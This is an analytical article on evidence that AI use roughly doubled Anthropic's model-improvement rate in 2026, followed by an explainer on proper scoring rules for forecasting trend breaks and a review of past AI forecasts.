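METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put AECI growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Most METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

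The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, because compute was still growing but no faster than before. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. If the rate went from 1 to 1.9, 80% of that 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7.

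Most of the evidence for that attribution is secret. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster.

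Readers can therefore examine the AECI trend but have to trust METR on much of the rest. It helps a little that METR lists ways it could be wrong. It may have overestimated the acceleration, because AECI favours tasks with checkable answers and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, or underestimated it, because some growth rates had recently risen further.

### Why unreleased models raised the estimate

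Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, published shortly before METR's figure, gave a ratio of about 1.7. METR's figure was higher mainly because it counted models that Anthropic had not released. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, these included Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that, with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos brought a one-off jump and that progress then continued at its old rate. In that case, later models would have fallen further and further below the faster trend line. The unreleased models kept up with that line, which rules out this explanation.

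A smaller change of slope is still possible. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds, in an informal check by eye, that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well. Such a jump can complicate the threshold. If the old rate is 15.5 points a year, a year with a jump of 5.8 points and growth at 1.63 times the old rate brings about 31 points, or double the old rate. The next year brings only about 25. Progress would have doubled for one year, but most readers of the policy probably have a lasting doubling in mind.

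Adding unreleased models also makes the slope look too steep if an analyst dates them by the end of training but dates public models by their release, because the newest models then appear too early. At 29 points a year, the rate on METR's chart, a model dated two months early would seem almost 5 points ahead of the trend.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Whether AI could have caused a doubling of progress depends on how much it speeds up researchers. Anthropic notes in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress, because research also needs computing power.

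Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how large the effect on researchers would have to be. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The calculation starts with effective compute. Let c be the share of its growth, measured in doublings, that comes from training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, then for overall progress to double, algorithms have to improve faster by a factor of

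(2 − c) / (1 − c)

In the policy's example, compute contributes half of the growth (c = 1/2), so the factor is 3. Algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year instead of 3 times, because compute still contributes a threefold gain and 3 × 27 = 81. If compute contributes only a third of the growth, the factor is 2.5.

Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to the discovery of better algorithms. If that computing power stays fixed, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so doubling the speed takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, researchers would need to work about ten times as fast as they would without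 AI.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in April, uses different assumptions and estimates that a doubling would need an uplift of about five times. Anthropic had observed an uplift of about four times and estimated that a doubling would need one "roughly an order of magnitude larger".

| Source | Speed-up of labour needed to double overall progress |
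|---|---|
| Redwood Research | about 5 times |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Greenblatt understood it | about 8 times |
| Cotra | about 10 times, after several months of faster progress |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40 times |

By October, Anthropic's staff reported that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That would be enough to double the pace of progress according to every estimate except Anthropic's own. But the figure comes from informal Slack polls, and METR treated it as very weak evidence. People gave their answers little thought, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

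In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research, finding that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence.

Records of work avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The result assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it. Even if it holds, an uplift of just over two would be far too small to double overall progress on any estimate in the table. Showing that AI is the main cause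 would therefore require a much larger effect than the code data can establish.

### Forecasts of the acceleration

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study report, had already pointed to economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. But METR's staff thought a clear acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising. Research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so doubling its pace would require a remarkable increase in other inputs.

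According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That whole range is below METR's 95% interval. If the forecast covered only the speed-up caused by AI, it was still too low, because that part is about 1.7 times by METR's central figures. The forecast was closer to METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 for Anthropic. The forecast was probably too low, but it had no specified measure or resolution date, so the size of the error is unclear.

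A small speed-up was a reasonable expectation on the evidence available early in the year. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the announcement of Mythos, estimated that AI made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast by the spring. If that speed-up applied to all research labour, Cotra's assumptions with c at one half would give

(1 + √1.6) / 2 ≈ 1.13

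times the old rate of overall progress. To reach 1.9, the speed-up of labour has to be nearly eightfold. Someone who assumed that AI's help would grow gradually from 1.6 had little reason to predict that.

### A steady rate at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind looked for acceleration in its own work and did not find any. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment. Under Anthropic's policy, acceleration from those causes would not count.

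This makes it risky to treat Anthropic's slope as the slope of AI as a whole. It doesn't contradict METR's result, because the two companies may be progressing at different rates and use different indices. DeepMind's position may also be changing. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

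In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmark trends overstate progress on real work. In internal OpenAI data, the length of real tasks that the company's models complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail. The argument does not undermine the 1.9 figure as a measure of well-specified tasks, but it weakens any inference from that figure to research, where many tasks are messy and hard to check.

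### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

Anthropic's public risk report in August put AI's acceleration of its research below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, but that Anthropic thought it plausible the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

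On 6 November Cotra argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, because progress had about doubled, more compute was not the reason, and AI was probably the main cause of the continued speed. On this reading, METR's findings meet the policy's requirements for both the size and the cause of the acceleration.

The best argument against Cotra's view is that METR's baseline may be too low. METR compared the past year with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy also requires progress to be double the fastest extended rate achieved without significant help from AI. If Anthropic had an earlier stretch of faster progress, the ratio would be lower than 1.9. Also, at an old rate of about 15 points a year, the difference between 1.9 and 2 is only 1.5 points over a year. That is less than the uncertainty in a typical model's score, so the observed data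 can't establish whether the true ratio is above or below 2.

Anthropic relied on expectations about future progress when it declared its acceleration threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change in Anthropic's position through the documents the company filed for its stock market listing. On 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet it. The next day, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". This is compatible with the system card, which assessed a released model rather than future progress.

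A good reason to act on an expectation is that an acceleration appears in benchmark scores only after the research behind it has taken place. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. But an expectation is a forecast, and Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much faster they would make progress or by when. Zinner points out that the redactions also cover forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and the implications of meeting the threshold.

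### Limits on a level of capability

A threshold for acceleration needs a baseline, a breakpoint and an explanation of the cause, and Anthropic's experience shows how open each is to dispute. A company can avoid all three by limiting the level of a measure instead of its rate of change. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

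Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training, so lower is better. If a model assigns probability p to the correct next piece of text, the loss for that piece is −ln p, and the model's loss is the average over a large body of text. A model that always gave the correct piece a 10% chance would have a loss of about 2.3, and one that always gave it a 20% chance would have a loss of about 1.6.

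Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and supports shared measures for pacing AI development, but argues that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it does not affect pretraining loss. A company could keep that loss just above an agreed floor and still make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning, which probably produced much of the acceleration of 2024.

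## How trend-break forecasts are scored

The formula for pretraining loss, −ln p, is also a forecasting score, and anyone can use it to score forecasts of trend breaks.

### Scores for a yes-or-no question

Let p be the probability that a forecaster gave to a break in a certain year, and let o be 1 if the break came and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist who introduced it in 1950, is

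(p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, one who was certain and wrong scores 1, and one who said 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is −ln p if the break came and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't. It differs most from the Brier score near certainty. If a break comes, a forecaster who gave it 1% instead of 5% has a Brier score of 0.98 instead of 0.90, but a logarithmic score of 4.6 instead of 3.0. A forecaster who gave it 0% has an infinite logarithmic score, which no later success can offset. According to *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), if the events are independent, the forecaster with the best logarithmic total is the one who gave the highest joint probability to all the outcomes that occurred.

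Both scores are strictly proper, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. This means that forecasters get the best score on average only by reporting the probability they believe. For the Brier score, the proof takes one line. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

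The last term doesn't depend on the reported probability, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 30%, 0.25 for reporting 10% and 0.30 for reporting 0%.

Some scores that seem reasonable fail this test. If the score were the absolute difference between p and o, the same forecaster would expect a score of 0.3 + 0.4p and would do best by reporting 0%. So would anyone else who thinks a break is less likely than not, which probably includes most people in any single year.

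One way to score forecasts is to treat any probability above 50% as a "yes" and count the right and wrong calls. This doesn't reward dishonesty, but it discards most of the information in the forecasts. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that two forecasts on the same side of the threshold get the same score. For example, a forecaster who gave a break a 5% chance would score the same as one who gave it 40%.

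### A trend follower and a break forecaster

Suppose that each year a trend follower assigns a 5% probability to a trend break and a break forecaster assigns 40%. The table shows their Brier scores.

| | Trend follower | Break forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| A year with a break | 0.9025 | 0.36 |
| A year without one | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| Ten years with one break | 0.925 | 1.8 |
| Ten years with two breaks | 1.825 | 2.0 |
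| Ten years with three breaks | 2.725 | 2.2 |

The trend follower does better when breaks come in fewer than 22.5% of years, the midpoint between 5% and 40%. This is because the formula above gives a lower average score to the forecaster whose p is closer to q, the actual frequency of breaks.

A skill score expresses the result relative to a baseline forecast:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

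A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one who only matches the baseline has a skill of 0. With the trend follower as the baseline, the break forecaster's skill is −0.95 after ten years with one break and 0.19 after ten years with three.

A weak baseline makes a forecaster look better. Against someone who always says 0%, the break forecaster's skill in the three-break decade rises from 0.19 to 0.27. Against someone who says 30% every year, it is slightly negative, because that person's total of 2.1 is slightly lower. The break forecaster estimated how often breaks come better than the trend follower did, but could not tell which years would have them. A forecaster who said 40% in the three break years and 5% in the other seven would have a total of 1.1 and a skill of 0.60 against the trend follower.

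Which forecaster wins can also depend on the score used. In the decade with two breaks, the trend follower has the better Brier total, but the break forecaster has the better logarithmic total, 5.9 against 6.4. The break-even frequency is 18% under the logarithmic score and 22.5% under the Brier score, because the logarithmic score penalizes giving only 5% to something that happens relatively more. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out that strictly proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently. Forecasters should therefore agree on the score before the results come in.

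### The forecaster's dilemma

After a decade with one break, the trend follower's total is about half the break forecaster's, and lower is better. But people tend to ask who was right just after something dramatic has happened, and in the year of the break the break forecaster did better, scoring 0.36 to the trend follower's 0.90. Someone who had predicted a break with certainty every year would have a perfect score for that year but a very poor total of 9 for the decade.

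*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem and gives examples. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter after the L'Aquila earthquake, which they had not warned of. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

Lerch and colleagues also simulated the problem. They generated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a signal and some noise. An ideal forecaster knew the signal and reported it. An "extremist" also knew it but added 2.5 to every forecast, which was 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes. Over all outcomes, the ideal forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the ideal forecaster.

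The extremist wins on the extreme cases because the highest outcomes mostly occur when the noise is large and positive. No one can predict the noise, so honest forecasts of those cases are too low on average. When the signal was strong compared with the noise, the ideal forecaster won even on the extreme cases. The problem is therefore worst for events that are hard to predict, such as trend breaks.

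Scoring only the years with a trend break distorts probability forecasts too. If an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, a forecaster who believes the distribution is g(y) gets the best expected score by reporting one proportional to w(y) × g(y). Ignoring the years without a break gives them a weight of zero, so the best report is a 100% chance of a break every year, whatever the forecaster believes.

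Evaluators can avoid bias by deciding which years to score before they know what happened in them. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that separating forecasts by outcome is enough to bias the evaluation. Evaluators can safely group them by the stated probability instead. For example, they can take every year given a 40% chance of a break and check whether about 40% of those years had one. In the decade with one break, only 10% of the years had a break.

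### Missed recessions and false alarms

Economists have been scoring forecasts of turning points for decades. In *Scoring the Leading Indicators*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1989) studied an index of economic series that tend to turn before the whole economy does. They converted the index into a probability of a turning point, updated it as new readings arrived, and applied formal scoring rules to the probabilities. Analysts can also count missed turns and false alarms, but then they have to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed turn.

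Which forecaster is more useful depends on who is using the forecast. Suppose a company loses 1 unit of money if it prepares for a break that doesn't come, and 9 if it is unprepared for one that does. It should then prepare whenever the probability of a break is above 10%, which means every year if it uses the break forecaster's probabilities and never if it uses the trend follower's. With one break in ten years, either policy costs 9. With two breaks, preparing every year costs 8 and never preparing costs 18, so the company is better off with the break forecaster even though the trend follower has the better Brier score.

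Recession forecasts have a poor record. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared average private-sector forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. Output fell in 153 of the 1,306 country-years, or about 12%.

| | Forecasts made in April of the year before | Forecasts made in October of the year itself |
|---|---|---|
| Recessions forecast | 5 of 153 | 118 of 153 |
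| Recessions missed | 148 | 35 |
| False alarms | 8 | 33 |
| Total errors | 156 | 68 |

Someone who always said "no recession" would have made 153 errors, three fewer than the economists made in April of the year before. If each forecast counts as a probability of 0% or 100%, the total Brier score equals the number of errors. A constant forecast of 12% would have scored 135, so the economists' skill relative to that forecast was about −0.15 in April and 0.50 by October of the following year. This comparison is a little unfair to the economists, because they published growth figures and not probabilities. An economist who forecasts growth of 0.5% may well think a recession quite likely.

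The gap between the two columns shows why a score should be reported with the forecast's lead time. By October of a recession year, most of the recession has already happened. A forecaster who predicts a break in an AI trend after the statistical tests have begun to detect it has a similar advantage over one who predicted it a year earlier.

By October of the year before a recession, the economists had lowered their growth forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, but by far too little. Successive revisions also tended to go in the same direction, which suggests that the economists were slow to take in bad news. Forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were almost identical, and those made in April of the year before missed 147 of the recessions. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported a separate count covering more countries, in which the IMF had projected 111 slumps by the spring of the year they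 occurred, fewer than a quarter of the true number.

An and colleagues considered whether forecasters miss recessions because they lack information or because they avoid predicting them, since a false alarm might damage a forecaster's reputation more than a correct call would help it. They found that forecasters missed booms in much the same way, which gives some support to the first explanation.

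### Scores for a date or a level

A forecaster who gives a whole range of dates or levels needs a different score. Let F(s) be the probability that the forecaster gave to the break coming by time s, and let t be the time it came. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds

where 1{s ≥ t} is 0 before the break and 1 from then on. At each moment s, the expression being added up is the Brier score for the question "Will the break have come by now?", so the CRPS is the area under a curve of Brier scores. It is in units of time, and for a forecaster who names a single date it is simply the size of the error.

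The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), on which lower is better, rewards precision only when the precise forecast is about right. For example, a narrow forecaster spreads the probability of a break evenly over the 12 months of 2027, and a wide forecaster spreads it evenly over the 36 months from 2027 to 2029. If the break comes in the middle of 2027, the narrow forecaster scores 1 month and the wide forecaster scores 7 months. If it comes in the middle of 2028, the narrow forecaster scores 10 months and the wide forecaster scores 3 months.

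The same formula works for levels. Epoch AI projects a record of 170 points for 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. This forecast is roughly a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. It would score about 0.7 points if the record were 170, and about 4.4 if it were 176.

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* criticises the CRPS for favouring outcomes near the middle of the forecast distribution, even if the forecaster gave them almost no probability. This matters for trend breaks because a forecaster often expects one of two distinct outcomes. Suppose someone thinks the ECI is equally likely to keep its pace next year, gaining 13 to 17 points, or to double it, gaining 28 to 32. The CRPS, for which lower is better, would be 3.9 if the gain were 15 points, which the forecaster thought quite likely, but 3.4 if it were 22.5, which the forecaster thought impossible. The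 logarithmic score, which for a continuous quantity is minus the logarithm of the probability density at the outcome, would be infinite in the second case.

The CRPS also depends on the scale used to measure the outcome. If one forecaster predicts a time horizon of 30 hours, another predicts 100, and the answer is 60, the lower forecast is closer in hours but the higher one is closer in doublings. A smooth change of scale can't alter the ranking under the logarithmic score. But that score gives no credit for probability placed near the outcome, and it requires a density, which a forecaster who names a single date or level hasn't supplied. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* recommends always including the logarithmic score, which seems sensible if the forecaster has supplied a full distribution.

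### The right break at the wrong date

When each year is a separate question, a forecaster who expects a break a year too early can score worse than one who doesn't expect it at all. Suppose a forecaster gives a break a 40% chance in 2027 and 5% in 2028, and it happens in 2028. The forecaster's Brier scores for the two years add up to 1.06. Lower scores are better, and the trend follower, who gave 5% both times, scores 0.91.

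The ranked probability score avoids this by asking, at the end of each year, whether the break has come yet:

RPS = Σ (Fⱼ − Oⱼ)²

Here Fⱼ is the probability the forecaster gave to a break by the end of year j, and Oⱼ is 1 if the break has happened by then and 0 if it hasn't. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) explains that the score penalizes probability placed far from the true category more than probability placed next to it.

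Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance that the trend breaks in 2027 and 10% each to 2028, 2029 and "later or never". Another gives 10% to each of the three years and 70% to "later or never". If the break comes in 2028, their logarithmic scores are equal because both gave that year 10%. But the ranked probability score, where lower is better, is 0.54 for the first forecaster, who expected the break a year early, and 1.14 for the second, who expected no break before 2030.

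Whether the early forecaster deserves the better score depends on what the forecast is used for. An investor who had to sell in a particular year might have lost as much by following either forecaster. A government planning for the end of the decade would have been better prepared with the early forecast.

A simpler option is to accept any break within a stated margin of the predicted date. The baseline then needs the same margin. If breaks come at random in 10% of years, a prediction with a two-year margin either way covers five years and has a 41% chance of coming true by luck.

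### Breaks that have not come by the evaluation date

Many forecasts of trend breaks reach their evaluation date before any break has happened. Statisticians call these cases right-censored because they know the event didn't happen before the cut-off, but not whether or when it will happen later.

Scoring only the breaks that have already happened can favor forecasters who predict breaks too early. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated 10,000 products that last six months on average. They compared an honest forecaster with a pessimist who had the same information but predicted failures too early. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed, and on those products alone the pessimist had the better CRPS (0.24 against 0.32, where lower is better). This is another form of the forecaster's dilemma, because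 a pessimist looks right on the products that fail first.

The correct method is to cut off the forecast at the same point as the data. If τ is the evaluation date, the CRPS becomes

∫₀^τ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds

and the logarithmic score is −ln f(t) if the break came before τ, where f is the forecaster's probability density, and −ln(1 − F(τ)) if it didn't. All the probability that the forecaster placed after τ counts as a single outcome, "not yet". With a cut-off at six months, this version of the CRPS put the honest forecaster ahead, at 0.23 against 0.28.

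If no break has come by the end of 2028, the wide forecaster, who gave a two-thirds chance of a break by then, has a CRPS of 3.6 months. The narrow forecaster, who was certain of a break in 2027, has a CRPS of 16 months, and the trend follower has one of less than 0.1. Their logarithmic scores are 1.1, infinity and 0.1 respectively. A forecaster who gave the same probabilities as the wide forecaster for 2027 and 2028, but gave the remaining third to "never" instead of 2029, would have the same scores, because nothing has happened yet to show which of the two is right.

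The ranking of forecasters can change with the evaluation date τ. In Taggart and colleagues' simulation, a well-informed forecaster who expected failures later than they occurred scored better than a less informed but unbiased one at six months, but worse at twelve. Forecasters should therefore fix the evaluation dates in advance, since someone could otherwise choose a date that favours a particular forecaster.

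Taggart and colleagues also prove that no score of this kind works for a forecaster who gives only an average date. An evaluator can score a median date by changing the forecast date and the actual date to τ whenever either falls after τ, then measuring the distance between the two.

Some cut-offs arrive at random rather than on a date fixed in advance. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, extend the method to these cases by averaging over the times at which the data might have ended. They assume that the cut-off carries no information about when the event would have happened, beyond what is already known about the case. A measure of AI progress breaks this assumption when models become too capable for it to measure, as happened with METR's time horizon, because the end of the data is then itself a sign of fast progress.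 An evaluator who treated it as a random interruption would score forecasts of a slowdown too generously.

### Few breaks and correlated questions

Even with a proper scoring rule, ten years is too short to show reliably which forecaster is better. Suppose the true chance of a break is 30% a year, so the break forecaster's 40% is closer than the trend follower's 5%. The trend follower still has a 38% chance of getting the better Brier score over ten years, which happens if there are two breaks or fewer. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about a hundred years of forecasts. If the true chance is 10% a year, the trend follower is the better forecaster and has only a 7% chance of losing over ten years.

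Economists often check such comparisons with the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference between two forecasters' scores by its standard error. A result above about 2 or below about −2 is significant at the usual 5% level. Neither lead is significant, since the break forecaster's lead in the decade with three breaks gives 0.5 and the trend follower's much larger lead in the decade with one break gives 1.3.

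Asking more questions helps less than it seems to, because the answers tend to move together. If a new training method speeds up AI, the ECI, the time horizon and a mathematics index may all break upward in the same quarter, and a forecaster who expected the method to work will be right three times for one reason. If every pair of n questions has a correlation of ρ between its scores, they contain about as much evidence as

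n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty questions are worth about two. The recession data have the same weakness. Of the 153 recessions that An and colleagues studied, 40 happened in 2009, so an economist who foresaw one global slump would have been right about a quarter of the whole sample.

Forecasts that cover overlapping periods are scored partly on the same data. For example, two forecasts of 12-month growth made a month apart share eleven months. The Diebold–Mariano test can account for this by using a larger standard error, but estimating that error well takes more data than most AI series have.

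Forecasters can get more evidence by scoring the whole series, not only its breaks. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues tested how often different scores could identify the better of two forecasts. When extreme cases were rare, the ordinary logarithmic score succeeded far more often than scores that concentrated on those cases. For AI, forecasters would give a distribution for the ECI's gain in every quarter. Ten years would then provide forty results instead of one or three, and a forecaster who expects a break would have to show how it would change each of them.

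## What the record of AI forecasts shows

Almost no one has published AI forecasts quarter by quarter. The record consists of surveys, tournaments and written scenarios, most of which give a level for a single date. Much of it concerns 2025 and 2026, so it shows how forecasters handled the 2024 speed-up after it happened.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the forecasts of several groups with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

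Many of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The panel's first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), found that panel members expected far less than company leaders claimed. Todd is also a member. The table shows four of the forecasts in the review.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
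|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

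Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's. Even the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters didn't expect a score of at least 60% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro until 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

The timing of Todd's review makes it more likely to find underestimates. A forecast for the end of 2026 that was too low can be proven wrong by July, but one that was too high can't be proven wrong before 31 December. For example, Todd's own median of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue may still prove too high. The forecasts that have already failed are therefore all underestimates, though this bias can't explain a miss as large as 32% against 94%.

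### Doubt that the break would last

Todd attributes many of the errors to uncertainty about the 2024 break. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would continue or progress would return to its old pace. Todd's forecasts often fell about halfway between the two, but progress stayed on the faster trend. Todd also gave too little weight to the possibility of further acceleration.

The LEAP question about the 80% time horizon can be used to check this explanation. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. If the horizon doubled every seven months, as on METR's original trend, it would reach about 3.4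 hours by then. If it doubled every 89 days, as it has since 2024, it would reach about 11 hours.

Two years after the break, the experts' and superforecasters' medians still matched the old trend rather than falling halfway between the old and new ones. Todd's forecast of 6 hours does fit the explanation, because it requires two doublings, about halfway between the 1.2 on the old trend and the 2.9 on the new one. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

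A forecast halfway between two growth rates can be reasonable. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 thought the ECI was equally likely to grow by 8 points a year or by 15. Forecasting the average, 11.5 points, would minimise the expected squared error, even though the forecaster thought growth close to that rate was unlikely. If half of all such speed-ups faded, people who forecast the average would do well over many breaks. The 2024 speed-up lasted, but one case can't show whether 50% was too low a probability for that. A probability distribution with a peak at each rate would have expressed the uncertainty more accurately than a single number.

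Todd's second mistake concerned the scale. On a test that AI has barely begun to solve, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. The log-odds rise by 0.7 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, but by only 0.2 between 10% and 12%. Someone who extends low scores in a straight line will therefore underestimate later scores, even if the underlying trend doesn't change.

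### Forecasts for 2025

The forecasts for 2025 have all reached their deadline, and some were too high and others too low. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
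| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

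The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some respondents didn't extend the existing trend, arguing that the tasks were hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous.

The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right because it combined a group that guessed too low with one that guessed too high. During the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, up from the previous record of 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3 had passed the first group's forecast for the end of 2025 a year early. The second group may have read too much into one result, as Epoch AI's own highest score for o3 was only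 about 19%.

The choice of forecasters mattered more than the date of the forecast. In August 2025, most LEAP members expected a score below 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. More than half a year earlier, the AI Digest's respondents had expected 40% by the end of 2025. Most of these respondents had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Within this group, people with shorter timelines scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

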